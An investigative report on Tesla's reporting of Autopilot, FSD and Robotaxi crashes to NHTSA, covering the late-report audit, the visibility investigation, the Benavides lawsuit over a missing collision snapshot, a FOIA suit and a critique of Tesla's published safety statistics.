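On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. On 9 October the agency opened a file, DP26010, to decide whether to grant the petition and investigate. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles and lists four reports of the problem, but no crashes or injuries.

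Under the General Order, an incident without an impact is not a crash, so Tesla did not have to report the alleged speeding past a school. A safety regulator would plainly want to know about such behaviour before a child is hurt. Tesla presumably has the speed and position of every Robotaxi on every trip, and could work out how often its cars exceed a school-zone limit. NHTSA learned of the allegation from a member of the public, who sent it links to social media posts.

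Within weeks of the 2025 launch, people filmed Robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly, and NHTSA contacted Tesla after the videos appeared, CBS News reported. These incidents involved no reported collision. The agency can ask Tesla for data on them only once it knows they occurred, and videos will mostly come from places where riders and bystanders are filming.

### Looking for a crash without a report

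Two incidents from 2026 are worth checking against Tesla's Robotaxi reports.

In early October, a Reddit user photographed a gold Cybercab on South Broad Street in Philadelphia with the outer panel of its left door missing. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, judged from the photos that the impact was slow, with the glass intact and only minor damage elsewhere. The Reddit user had not seen the crash. It can't be the Philadelphia crash already on file, which happened on a highway at 53 mph in September.

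The photographs don't show whether Tesla has to report the crash to NHTSA. If the driver was steering and the software had been off for more than 30 seconds, it doesn't. If the software was on and Tesla treats the car as Level 2, it probably doesn't either, unless someone went to hospital. The missing door panel would be enough to require a report only if the car counts as an ADS, in which case the damage would qualify because the repair would surely cost more than $1,000. The monthly report would then have been due on 15 November, too late for the latest release.

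The second incident is a better test. Shortly before the Cybercab's launch, TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* described a Robotaxi hitting a row of posts. If the car was driving itself on a public road in August with no monitor aboard, the crash should be among the nine driverless crashes Tesla reported for that month. The crash narratives are now readable, so anyone could search them for a fixed-object crash in the right city within minutes, but nobody seems to have published the result. A wider check of Tesla's Robotaxi reports would need only a list of filmed incidents with their places and dates.

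## Federal inquiries into late and missing reports

NHTSA has questioned Tesla about its reporting in two investigations. One is an audit the agency opened in August 2025. The other is about how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust, and NHTSA found a reporting problem during that investigation.

### Audit query AQ25002

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla's crash reporting, which examines whether the company met a legal duty, not whether its cars have a defect. In the opening document, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), the agency wrote that Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The rules at the time required companies to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis.

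Tesla told the agency that its data collection had been at fault and that it had fixed the problem. It did not respond to a request for comment, according to PBS News Hour's *NTSB investigating why Tesla is slow in reporting crashes involving self-driving technology*. (The headline names the wrong agency.)

The audit resulted from NHTSA's own review of General Order reports. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025), a companion page for listing any owner complaints behind the case, lists none. Reviewing submitted reports can identify late ones but not missing ones, so NHTSA had to ask Tesla about those.

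### The 123 late reports

NHTSA attached a list of 123 report numbers to the opening document and to both of its later letters. (In the letters, a missing space joins two of the numbers, so a quick count gives 122.) Every number ends in "-1", which marks the first version of a report, so these are not late updates to reports Tesla had filed on time.

The list comes to about 5 percent of the Tesla driver-assistance reports that the NTSB counted through the end of 2025. The true share of late reports could be higher, because NHTSA was looking for delays of several months. A report that was due in a day but arrived three weeks later would probably not be on the list.

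The report numbers also roughly indicate when Tesla filed, because they rise over time. Tesla had filed fewer than 3,000 reports, but some have numbers above 11,000, so companies must share one sequence.

| Range of report numbers | Late Tesla reports |
|---|---|
| 5800 to 6399 | 18 |
| 7023 to 7399 | 19 |
| 7667 to 7897 | 10 |
| 8310 to 9342 | 7 |
| 9686 to 10160 | 65 |
| 10530 to 11020 | 4 |

More than half of the late reports fall in one short stretch of report numbers, which probably contains most of the batch. But there were also earlier bursts, such as the one from 7383 to 7399, where 13 of the 17 numbers are late Tesla reports. A single fault followed by a single clean-up would not produce that pattern, so either the fault came back or Tesla found its backlog in stages.

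### What NHTSA asked in September

NHTSA sent its questions on 25 September 2025, with answers due by 6 November. For each of the 123 reports, it asked when Tesla first had notice of the crash. That date determines whether the report broke the rule.

In some reports, Tesla listed its source of notice as "Other: Internal Data Process Review". NHTSA asked what information that entry was based on, what every employee involved had done to discover the crash, and when the first of them learned of it. The phrase suggests that Tesla found these crashes by reviewing data it already held. If so, the reporting period had probably begun when Tesla received the data, perhaps months before anyone looked at it.

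Another possible cause is more favorable to Tesla. NHTSA had preliminary information that communication problems in one or more of the cars' modules had affected at least some of the reports. If a faulty module kept the crash record in the car, Tesla had no notice of the crash until it received the record or someone told the company. A report filed promptly after that would have been on time, even if the crash had happened long before. Tesla attributed the delays to an issue with "data collection", which fits either explanation.

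The agency asked for records that could separate the two:

- a dated list of outages since 12 August 2021 in Tesla's telematics feed and the database tools that search it, with the reports that each outage affected;
- the parts that might have failed to communicate, any tests of them, and any change of design or supplier;
- the history of any software that searches for reportable crashes and alerts staff, with the reason for each change.

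If the outages lined up with the bursts of report numbers, that would support Tesla's account, but any burst without a corresponding outage would need another explanation.

In the letter's fifth question, NHTSA turned from late reports to missing ones. It wrote that it had received information alleging crashes under Autopilot or FSD that customers had told Tesla about and that Tesla might not have reported. It did not say who had made the allegation. It told Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that the company had learned of through customer complaints, warranty claims or its service software and had not reported. A full answer would have been a list of Tesla's own violations. The question was also confusing, because it asked for each crash's General Order report number, which an unreported crash would not have.

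### The October letter

NHTSA sent a second letter on 10 October with the same reference number and list of reports, but a later deadline of 21 November. Tesla addressed its answer to the October letter, which seems to have replaced the first.

NHTSA dropped its demand for a list of unreported customer claims and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, especially when Tesla's own data doesn't support the allegations. Tesla could answer by describing a procedure, without identifying any missed crashes. The agency gave no reason for the change. It may have accepted that the original question was unworkable, or Tesla may have objected to it in the two weeks between the letters.

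In the new letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which The Independent had covered on 8 September. According to the headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. That would not excuse a missing report under the General Order, because the duty to report depends on whether the system was on, not on who was at fault. Tesla would have a good reason for not reporting the crash if it happened before the order took effect, or if nobody had alleged that the software was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact. This is the only crash that the agency has publicly named as missing from Tesla's reports.

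The October letter also gives the clearest public account of what went wrong. NHTSA understood that some of the data sources Tesla used for its reports "were not identifying incidents as intended". Once Tesla recognised this, it began searching the "older data" for reportable crashes. This suggests that Tesla already had much of the data, in which case many of the 123 reports would be violations.

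By August, Tesla had told NHTSA that the fault was fixed. In October, the agency was still asking Tesla to confirm that it had finished reviewing the older data, or to say which sources it had left to check. The review could be unfinished even if the fault was fixed, because a repaired search tool finds older crashes only when someone runs the search again. NHTSA ended its list of questions by asking Tesla to identify any data source for which its reporting might be incomplete "for any reason". That request covers much of the same information as the deleted question about customer claims, but Tesla can answer it by naming a database instead of a crash.

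### Tesla's answer

Tesla sent what it called an "initial response" on 21 November 2025, the day it was due, along with the request for permanent confidentiality. Almost all of the answers are hidden. Tesla claims that every remaining document answering the first question is entirely confidential, according to a note NHTSA (2025) placed in the file that day. That question covers the dates of notice and the reasons for each delay, so the public can't see the evidence that would settle whether the 123 reports broke the rule.

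Besides arguing that competitors could copy its systems, Tesla defended secrecy on the grounds that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand, that NHTSA had always treated such information as confidential, and that the answers contained full vehicle identification numbers. The last point is valid but justifies withholding only the numbers, which Tesla could black out before publishing the rest. A rival's engineers might learn something from a description of how Tesla's cars send data, but it is hard to see what they would gain from the date on which Tesla learned of a crash in 2023. NHTSA's chief counsel decides such claims, and no ruling on this one has been found.

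Tesla asked for extra time in NHTSA's separate inquiry into FSD's traffic violations, saying that a response in the audit was due on 16 January 2026 and that another case had deadlines on 23 January and 4 February. It called three large requests in short succession "unduly burdensome" and said they affected the quality of its responses. Tesla was arguing for an extension, but the remark is relevant to the audit, which is partly about whether Tesla gives NHTSA complete information.

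Nothing public shows whether Tesla met the January date. By early December 2026, more than 15 months after opening the audit, NHTSA did not appear to have announced a finding, a penalty or the end of the audit.

### The visibility investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four General Order reports of FSD crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more serious stage that can precede a recall. The number of vehicles under investigation grew from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. By then NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal.

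In the closing document for the first stage, NHTSA recorded Tesla's admission about its data and labelling limits, and said these limits could have led to under-reporting of these crashes during "portions" of the period under investigation. It did not specify which portions or how many crashes. NHTSA repeated the statement when it opened the second stage.

The labelling problem may be a different fault from the one in the audit. In the audit, Tesla said it had repaired a failure in its data collection. Here it described records that did not consistently identify which crashes involved FSD. If both accounts are right, Tesla could review every source of old data, truthfully tell NHTSA that it had finished, and still have missed FSD crashes that the records did not identify as such.

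NHTSA's summary attributes seven of the nine crashes to General Order or media reports and two to the manufacturer, and it gives General Order numbers for only seven. So Tesla apparently told NHTSA about two crashes that have no report number. Reports on these two could be missing, but the crashes may have been exempt, because the summary shows no injuries in either and the General Order exempts many Level 2 crashes without an injury. NHTSA hasn't said whether they were exempt.

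### The death reported seven months late

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. That delay would be lawful only if Tesla had no notice of the crash until late June. The day after filing, Tesla began developing an update to the system that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well. If the report was on time, Tesla started work on a relevant design change within about two days of first hearing of the death. That is possible, and NHTSA does not say that the crash prompted the update, but the sequence fits somewhat more easily with engineers having known about the crash for some time.

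This fatal crash is probably missing from the audit's list of 123, where one would expect to find it. Of the seven report numbers in the visibility case, only 13781-7181 is on that list. NHTSA doesn't say which number belongs to the fatal crash, but the order in which it gives them is a strong clue: 8004, 7181, 7381, 7767, 7964, 8977, 9267. The numbers rise steadily after the first, as they would if the crashes were listed by date and the oldest had been reported late, so the fatal crash is probably 8004.

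If so, the audit's list of 123 does not include all of Tesla's late reports, because it omits one that was seven months late and concerned a death. NHTSA may have left it out because Tesla had already explained the delay in the other investigation, or may have overlooked it.

The same inference helps date the reports on the audit's list. Of the 123 report numbers, 47 are below 8004, so Tesla had filed those reports by late June 2024. Tesla was therefore filing reports months late more than a year before NHTSA opened the audit. Anyone who compared the crash and submission dates in the agency's published data would have seen the gaps.

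### The requests of 2025 and 2026

During the first stage of the visibility case, NHTSA asked Tesla on 2 December 2025 for data on 22 crashes that the company had already reported, and on 3 March 2026 for data on 8 more. Tesla answered the first request within two weeks and the second within six days, and asked for confidentiality both times. An earlier answer in the same case has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

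All 30 of those crashes were in the General Order file. When NHTSA opened the second stage, it added six recent incidents to examine, which also came from the file. Their numbers are all higher than any on the audit's list, so their absence from that list doesn't show whether Tesla reported them on time.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, is broader. It requires Tesla to list every US crash in reduced visibility in which FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, with the General Order number of each, "if any". Tesla must also supply the available logs, video, police reports and customer complaints for each crash. A crash can qualify even if the only evidence of poor visibility is a customer's allegation.

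This comes close to a test that no outsider can run. NHTSA can take each crash without a report number and use the damage and injuries to decide whether Tesla should have reported it. But the test covers only one kind of crash, and it depends on Tesla identifying its FSD crashes, which Tesla said it could not do uniformly. It also uses a 15-second window, half the General Order's 30 seconds.

NHTSA also asked Tesla for the monthly mileage of each model since 1 July 2024, divided into FSD, Autopilot, Navigate on Autopilot (Tesla's older highway feature), cruise control and manual driving. The agency had declined in May to make mileage part of the General Order. With these figures, it could calculate crash rates for each system and check the totals that Tesla publishes.

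In August Tesla asked NHTSA for six more weeks to answer eight of its 24 questions, including the one requesting the crash list, and NHTSA agreed. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), those answers were due on 23 September. Tesla still had to answer the mileage question by 12 August. Neither the mileage nor the crash list appears to be public. Tesla has probably claimed confidentiality for both, given its record in this case.

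### Lateness, omission and intent

Late reporting is the best-established problem. NHTSA has identified 123 specific reports, and Tesla gave a cause for the delays instead of denying them. The agency still called the delays "potential" in October because Tesla might be able to show that it received notice late in some cases. To avoid a violation finding in the audit, Tesla would have to show this for nearly all of the reports.

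The evidence of missing reports is weaker than the evidence of late ones. NHTSA has an allegation from an unnamed source about customer claims, one fatal crash that it thought Tesla should explain, and a belief that poor labelling could have caused under-reporting. Each might have an innocent explanation, but together they justify NHTSA's questions. Neither they nor the 123 late reports give a basis for estimating how many reports are missing. The late reports show that Tesla's system missed many crashes for months, and that Tesla later found at least some of them.

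NHTSA has not accused Tesla of deliberately hiding crashes. The late reports are mild evidence against deliberate concealment, because a company trying to hide a crash would be unlikely to report it months later with the dates visible and a note that an internal review had found it. Neglect is a more plausible explanation. Tesla was filing late reports by June 2024, and in October 2025 NHTSA was still asking whether it had finished. A company that took the deadlines seriously might have treated such a long-running failure as urgent. NHTSA can seek a civil penalty without proving intent, since the law punishes a failure to report on time whatever the cause.

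### The Cruise precedent

The best-known penalties under the General Order were against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, on time under the one-day rule, but left out the dragging.

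On 30 September 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order, a binding settlement in which Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and submit a plan for complying with the General Order. For at least two years Cruise also had to meet the agency every quarter and report its fleet size, its mileage and whether its cars ran without a driver. The General Order doesn't require these exposure figures.

The Justice Department treated the same omission as a crime. In November 2024 the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors will drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms, which included a safety compliance programme and annual reports to the prosecutors.

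The two federal payments totaled $2 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise suffered more from losing the trust of regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, partly because officials believed it had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's $1.5 million penalty is a poor basis for estimating what Tesla might be fined for each late report. Cruise filed on time but omitted the worst fact about a single crash. Tesla filed 123 reports late, and nobody has shown that those reports left out anything its staff knew. The Cruise case does show that NHTSA will penalise a company over a single crash and add years of closer supervision.

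A criminal case against Tesla would need the kind of evidence prosecutors had against Cruise, whose employees knew about the dragging when the company sent its report. In the audit, NHTSA asked when the first Tesla employee learned of each crash found in the internal data review. If someone knew about a reportable crash and Tesla still held back the report, those dates could be the start of such a case. Dates just before the filings would support Tesla's claim that its systems had failed to flag the crashes.

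## Evidence from lawsuits and leaked files

People who sue Tesla can demand its records, question its engineers under oath and have an expert take apart the car's computer. The most revealing case so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a Miami jury was the first to find Autopilot defective, as Law360 reported in August 2025.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Her sister Neima sued Tesla on behalf of the estate in April 2021, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

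The crash happened two years before the General Order existed, so Tesla didn't have to report it to NHTSA. But the lawsuit showed in unusual detail what happened to a crash record after Tesla received it.

### The missing snapshot

In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the plaintiffs wanted what Tesla calls a collision snapshot, data that includes what the car's cameras detected before impact. Tesla said it didn't have the snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui used court records and testimony to trace what happened in their Washington Post investigation, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

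The car uploaded the snapshot automatically right after the crash, and Tesla's server sent back a confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server's copy too.

About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center for a visit arranged by one of Tesla's lawyers. One computer ran the center screen, and the other, the Autopilot control unit, still held the snapshot. A technician plugged the screen's computer into another Tesla, copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that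 contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit.

By 2024 the plaintiffs had spent years trying to get the snapshot and were preparing for trial without it. That summer they recovered both computers from the highway patrol, which had kept them for five years, and brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly, and an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs explained that starting it could trigger software updates and put the snapshot at risk.

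After long negotiations, the hacker searched a forensic copy that October. Within minutes he found the data, which had been marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along. This is hard to reconcile with testimony that someone had probably deleted the server's copy, unless Tesla kept more than one.

### Whether Tesla hid the data

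Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data because it showed that McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs showed the jury a video made from the same data, in which the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the parked truck. At 62 mph a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. Smith's argument therefore depends on how much earlier an attentive driver would have noticed the signs and reflectors at the end of the road.

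His argument about motive is weak. If Tesla couldn't find the snapshot, it didn't know whether the contents would help, so they can't explain how Tesla behaved before the hacker found it.

Adam Boumel, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, thought too much had gone wrong for it to be accidental. Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the case, did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. Her finding is the best evidence on intent, although it does not clear Tesla.

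For crash reporting, an honest failure to find the data is nearly as worrying as concealment. If the current General Order had applied in 2019, the upload would have counted as notice and Tesla's report would have been due on 30 April. Tesla would probably have heard about a death like this one from the police anyway. But it may learn of a less serious crash only by searching its servers, and in this case it failed for years to find a record its opponents were asking for. Smith told the jury, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did." Tesla also found the crashes behind some of the late reports in NHTSA's audit by reviewing data it already held.

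The testimony about deletion also raises a problem for Tesla's later review of its older data. If staff can delete crash records from the central database, the review could find only the crashes whose records survived. But this evidence concerns one record from 2019, and Tesla may keep other traces of a crash, such as a log of the air bag firing. NHTSA could ask Tesla what it deletes and when.

The Key Largo case also gives outsiders reason to check Tesla's claims that it received no data from a car, such as those it made after the fatal crashes Koopman described. The Key Largo car had transmitted its data within moments, and the plaintiffs could prove this only because the police had kept the car's computer. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Tesla says it has produced similar data in other lawsuits,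 so its failure to do so in this case may be unusual.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury deliberated for less than a day and found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Law360 reported the total verdict, $329 million, while most reports gave Tesla's share, $243 million. Tesla owes all $200 million in punitive damages and a third, roughly $43 million, of the approximately $129 million in compensation.

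Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. Angulo and Neima Benavides told the Post that they had turned down a confidential settlement from Tesla because they wanted the public to know how the company had treated them. If either side had accepted the other's offer, much of the testimony about the snapshot would probably never have become public.

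At the end of August 2025, Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. In its motion, Tesla dwelt on the data dispute, which it called an "irrelevant issue". A person familiar with the company's thinking told the Post that the dispute had probably influenced the jury heavily. If so, the award partly reflects how the jurors viewed Tesla's handling of evidence, and its size is a poor measure of how dangerous they thought Autopilot was.

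Bloom refused the request in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Carrier Management (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. They asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would cut Tesla's bill to about $170 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

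A coalition of business groups filed a brief the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page summarises the brief's arguments, which concern product liability law and the size of the award. Tesla could win on either point without anyone disputing that its server received the snapshot. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### Why so few cases reach a jury

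Thadani and Siddiqui wrote in 2025 that Tesla had twice defeated suits over design flaws in court and had settled at least four others before trial. Many crash victims can't sue. Chemello explained in *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* (2026) that Tesla's purchase agreement keeps owners' safety claims out of court unless they opt out by letter within 30 days of signing. Most owners don't know they can opt out. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing by the road and had no such agreement with Tesla over the car that hit them.

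Settlements keep other cases from going to trial. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 FSD crash that had prompted a federal defect investigation. The description fits the crash of 28 November 2023, which Tesla reported to NHTSA seven months later. If it is the same crash, a trial might have revealed when Tesla first learned of the death, which would show whether the report broke the rule. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its audit answers about such dates secret, so the settlement may have removed the public's best remaining way to find out.

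Cases like these can't establish how often Tesla loses or overlooks crash data, and they could overstate or understate the problem. When Tesla promptly hands over clear data, the two sides have less to dispute and the case is more likely to end quietly, so the trials that make news overrepresent disputes over evidence. But plaintiffs who never recover the car's computer may not be able to show that data is missing, and their cases never become known as data disputes.

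### The Washington Post's suit for the redacted reports

The Washington Post also sued NHTSA in May 2024 to obtain the information that Tesla had withheld about crashes under Autopilot and FSD. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the court assigned the case to Judge Tanya Chutkan, according to docket entries on Law360.

Tesla and NHTSA both defended the secrecy under a FOIA exemption for confidential commercial information. According to The Drive, Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, which could cause it "financial and economic harm". Even if that is true, the same argument would justify hiding any informative safety record, because competitors can learn how well a system works from the same crash reports as the public. NHTSA's position was awkward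 because it tells companies in its own General Order to keep confidentiality claims narrow.

Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (6 April 2026), a legal news summary, reports that the judge mostly sided with Tesla and NHTSA. The court found that the crash narratives and the hardware and software versions were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. It could not conclude that NHTSA had shown such harm for the third protected field, which records whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

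Outsiders still can't separate FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes because the software versions are secret. The design-domain field would be useful even without them. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* alleged that Tesla had negligently let Autopilot run on a road it wasn't designed for, and this field could show how common that is across thousands of crashes. The ruling, as Mealey's describes it, left the question of that field open, and Electrek found Tesla still redacting it in September 2026.

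Tesla released its Robotaxi narratives about a month after Mealey's reported the ruling. The ruling can't have forced the release, since Tesla had just won on narratives and the Post had sued a year before the Robotaxi service began. The win also makes it less likely that Tesla expected NHTSA's chief counsel to reject its Robotaxi confidentiality claims. Tesla more likely released the narratives because they gave a favorable impression.

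The release weakens Tesla's case for keeping the other narratives secret, although Tesla could argue that a few dozen Robotaxi narratives reveal much less than 4,000 from customers' cars. The judge ruled before the release, but the Post or anyone else could cite it in a new request.

Tesla invoked the same FOIA exemption in the audit and later in the visibility investigation. The ruling should help the company where those files resemble crash narratives. But the judge treated the design-domain field separately, which suggests that NHTSA must show harm for each kind of information, including the dates when Tesla learned of crashes.

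Even if the Post had fully won its FOIA lawsuit, it would have gained access only to the reports that Tesla filed. FOIA covers records the government holds, and NHTSA would usually have no record of a crash that Tesla never reported.

### Checking court records against the federal file

Researchers could use lawsuits to find missing crash reports. A lawsuit counts as notice of a crash under NHTSA's General Order, so researchers could list the suits alleging that Autopilot or FSD was on in a crash since mid-2021, keep those involving a death, hospital treatment or another outcome that requires a report, and look for each crash in NHTSA's file. Any crash missing from the file would be strong evidence of a violation. In September 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for a similar list of unreported customer claims but later dropped the question. Court dockets are public, so researchers wouldn't need Tesla's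 cooperation.

Dockets would also help show whether Tesla reported on time, because they normally record when the plaintiff served the company, while NHTSA's public file doesn't give the date the company learned of a crash. If Tesla's first report is dated two months after it was served, the report was late, no matter how Tesla first heard of the crash.

Checking lawsuits against Tesla's crash reports would probably make its reporting look more complete than it is. People who sue tend to have serious injuries and lawyers, and Tesla can't overlook a lawsuit as easily as a record on its servers. Suits also tend to come long after the crash. Neima Benavides filed hers three days short of two years afterwards, and in that time Tesla would normally have received the car's own data. Claims that go to arbitration under the purchase agreement would not appear in court dockets, so the list would contain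 fewer owners than bystanders like Angulo, although owners are the people most likely to know that the software was on.

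## Tesla's own published safety statistics

Tesla also voluntarily publishes crash statistics. Unlike its reports to NHTSA, these are totals, and Tesla decides what goes into them and what to compare them with. It doesn't release the individual crash records, so outsiders can't check the totals. But the figures include mileage, which the General Order doesn't collect, and they draw on the same kind of telemetry as most of Tesla's Level 2 reports.

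In November 2025, Tesla launched a web page about FSD (Supervised) that contains its main set of safety statistics. The launch came a few weeks after Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, urged companies to publish more data (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*).

### What Tesla counts

Tesla gives its collision definitions in its dashboard for European regulators and borrows them from a US rule on event data recorders. A collision is "major" if an air bag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt pre-tensioner, fires. It is "minor" if no such restraint fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla doesn't count gentler collisions, so one of its cars could kill a pedestrian without adding to either total, since the impact barely slows the car.

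Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. The company says this rule includes crashes in which the driver saw a hazard and took over, or the software disengaged, just before impact.

Tesla compares FSD with three groups: manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, early Teslas that lack them, and a "U.S. average". Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the "most direct and statistically valid" because the same telemetry covers both groups. The comparison with the US average shows a bigger advantage for FSD and gets most of the attention. To calculate that average, Tesla divides the miles that all US vehicles drive in a year by the number of vehicles in an NHTSA crash sample, which covers police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a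 tow.

### How the claims have changed

| Date | Claim | What Tesla counted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 10 times safer than human drivers | FSD and Autopilot together |
| November 2025 | 5.1 million miles per major collision, against 699,000 for the US average (about 7 times) | FSD |
| February 2026 | 5.3 million miles per major collision | FSD |
| November 2026 | 9 times fewer major collisions than human drivers | FSD |

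Reuters reported that Tesla's finance chief made the first claim on an earnings call. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives the launch figures, and Motorhead gives the latest multiple. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the counts behind the February rate, which were 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada.

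The multiple fell from 10 to 7 in November 2025 mainly because Tesla stopped including Autopilot. Tesla intends Autopilot only for highways, where cars cover long distances and crash less often than in cities, so including it had inflated the multiple.

The later rise from 7 to 9 times is harder to explain. With the launch baseline of 699,000 miles, 9 times would mean about 6.3 million miles between major collisions. But Motorhead, a persistent critic of the company, writes that Tesla's reports show the distance between collisions falling. Both could be true if the figure peaked during 2026 or if Tesla changed the baseline.

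Tesla's average miles per major collision could fall because more FSD driving takes place off highways, even if the software is no worse. According to Motorhead, non-highway driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of FSD miles between the November 2025 report and the October 2026 one. If FSD's crash rates on each kind of road had stayed at their levels in Tesla's 2025 data, that shift alone would have cut the average from about 5.1 million miles per major collision to 4.7 million.

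### Air bags against tow trucks

Reuters published an investigation of these statistics on 28 May 2026. It asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and 10 of them described the result as misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

The most serious flaw was that Tesla counted its own crashes only if a restraint such as an air bag had deployed, but counted other drivers' crashes if a vehicle had been towed. Many cars need a tow even when their air bags don't deploy. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters using air bag crashes on both sides. Tesla's claimed advantage fell from 10 times to about 3 times, and two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed.

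The same correction can be applied to the launch figures. Take 51 million miles of driving:

- Teslas using FSD would have 10 major collisions, at one every 5.1 million miles.
- Average US vehicles would have 73 tow-away involvements, at one every 699,000 miles. Dividing 73 by 10 gives Tesla's multiple of about 7.
- If air bags fired in a third of those 73, as Benedetti's result implies, the comparable number is about 24. The multiple falls to 2.4.

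No car in this example drives any differently. Only the definition of a crash has changed, and only for the other drivers.

Tesla says it used the tow-away sample because it was the best match among three federal databases. One of the others covers only deaths, and nearly 72 percent of the 2023 crashes in the other involved only property damage. That is a reasonable argument for the database, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used every crash in it. The sample records whether air bags fired, as Reuters pointed out, so Tesla could have selected those crashes. On its page, Tesla comes closest to explaining this when it says it kept filtering "strictly minimal" to avoid introducing bias.

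But Tesla made larger adjustments elsewhere. The federal sources don't split crashes by road type in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla split the US average using the pattern in its own manually driven cars. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions the same way, from the ratio of minor to major collisions among Teslas. The headline claim of 7 times fewer minor collisions is therefore not based on a national count of minor collisions, and any error in the baseline for major collisions also affects it.

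Tesla's definition also slightly raises its own crash count by including crashes that fired only a pre-tensioner, so a strict air bag count for FSD would be lower. This may explain why the corrected figures put the average US vehicle at about 2.1 million miles per air bag crash, barely worse than the 2.3 million that Tesla published for its manually driven cars with active safety features. Newer cars would probably do better than that, so a threefold correction may be somewhat too large for the FSD page.

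### Highway and city miles

Drivers use FSD disproportionately on highways, and the headline figure combines all roads. Tesla's European dashboard has enough detail to correct for this within Tesla's own fleet. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. Its FSD columns include only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, and its manual columns include only cars with active safety features.

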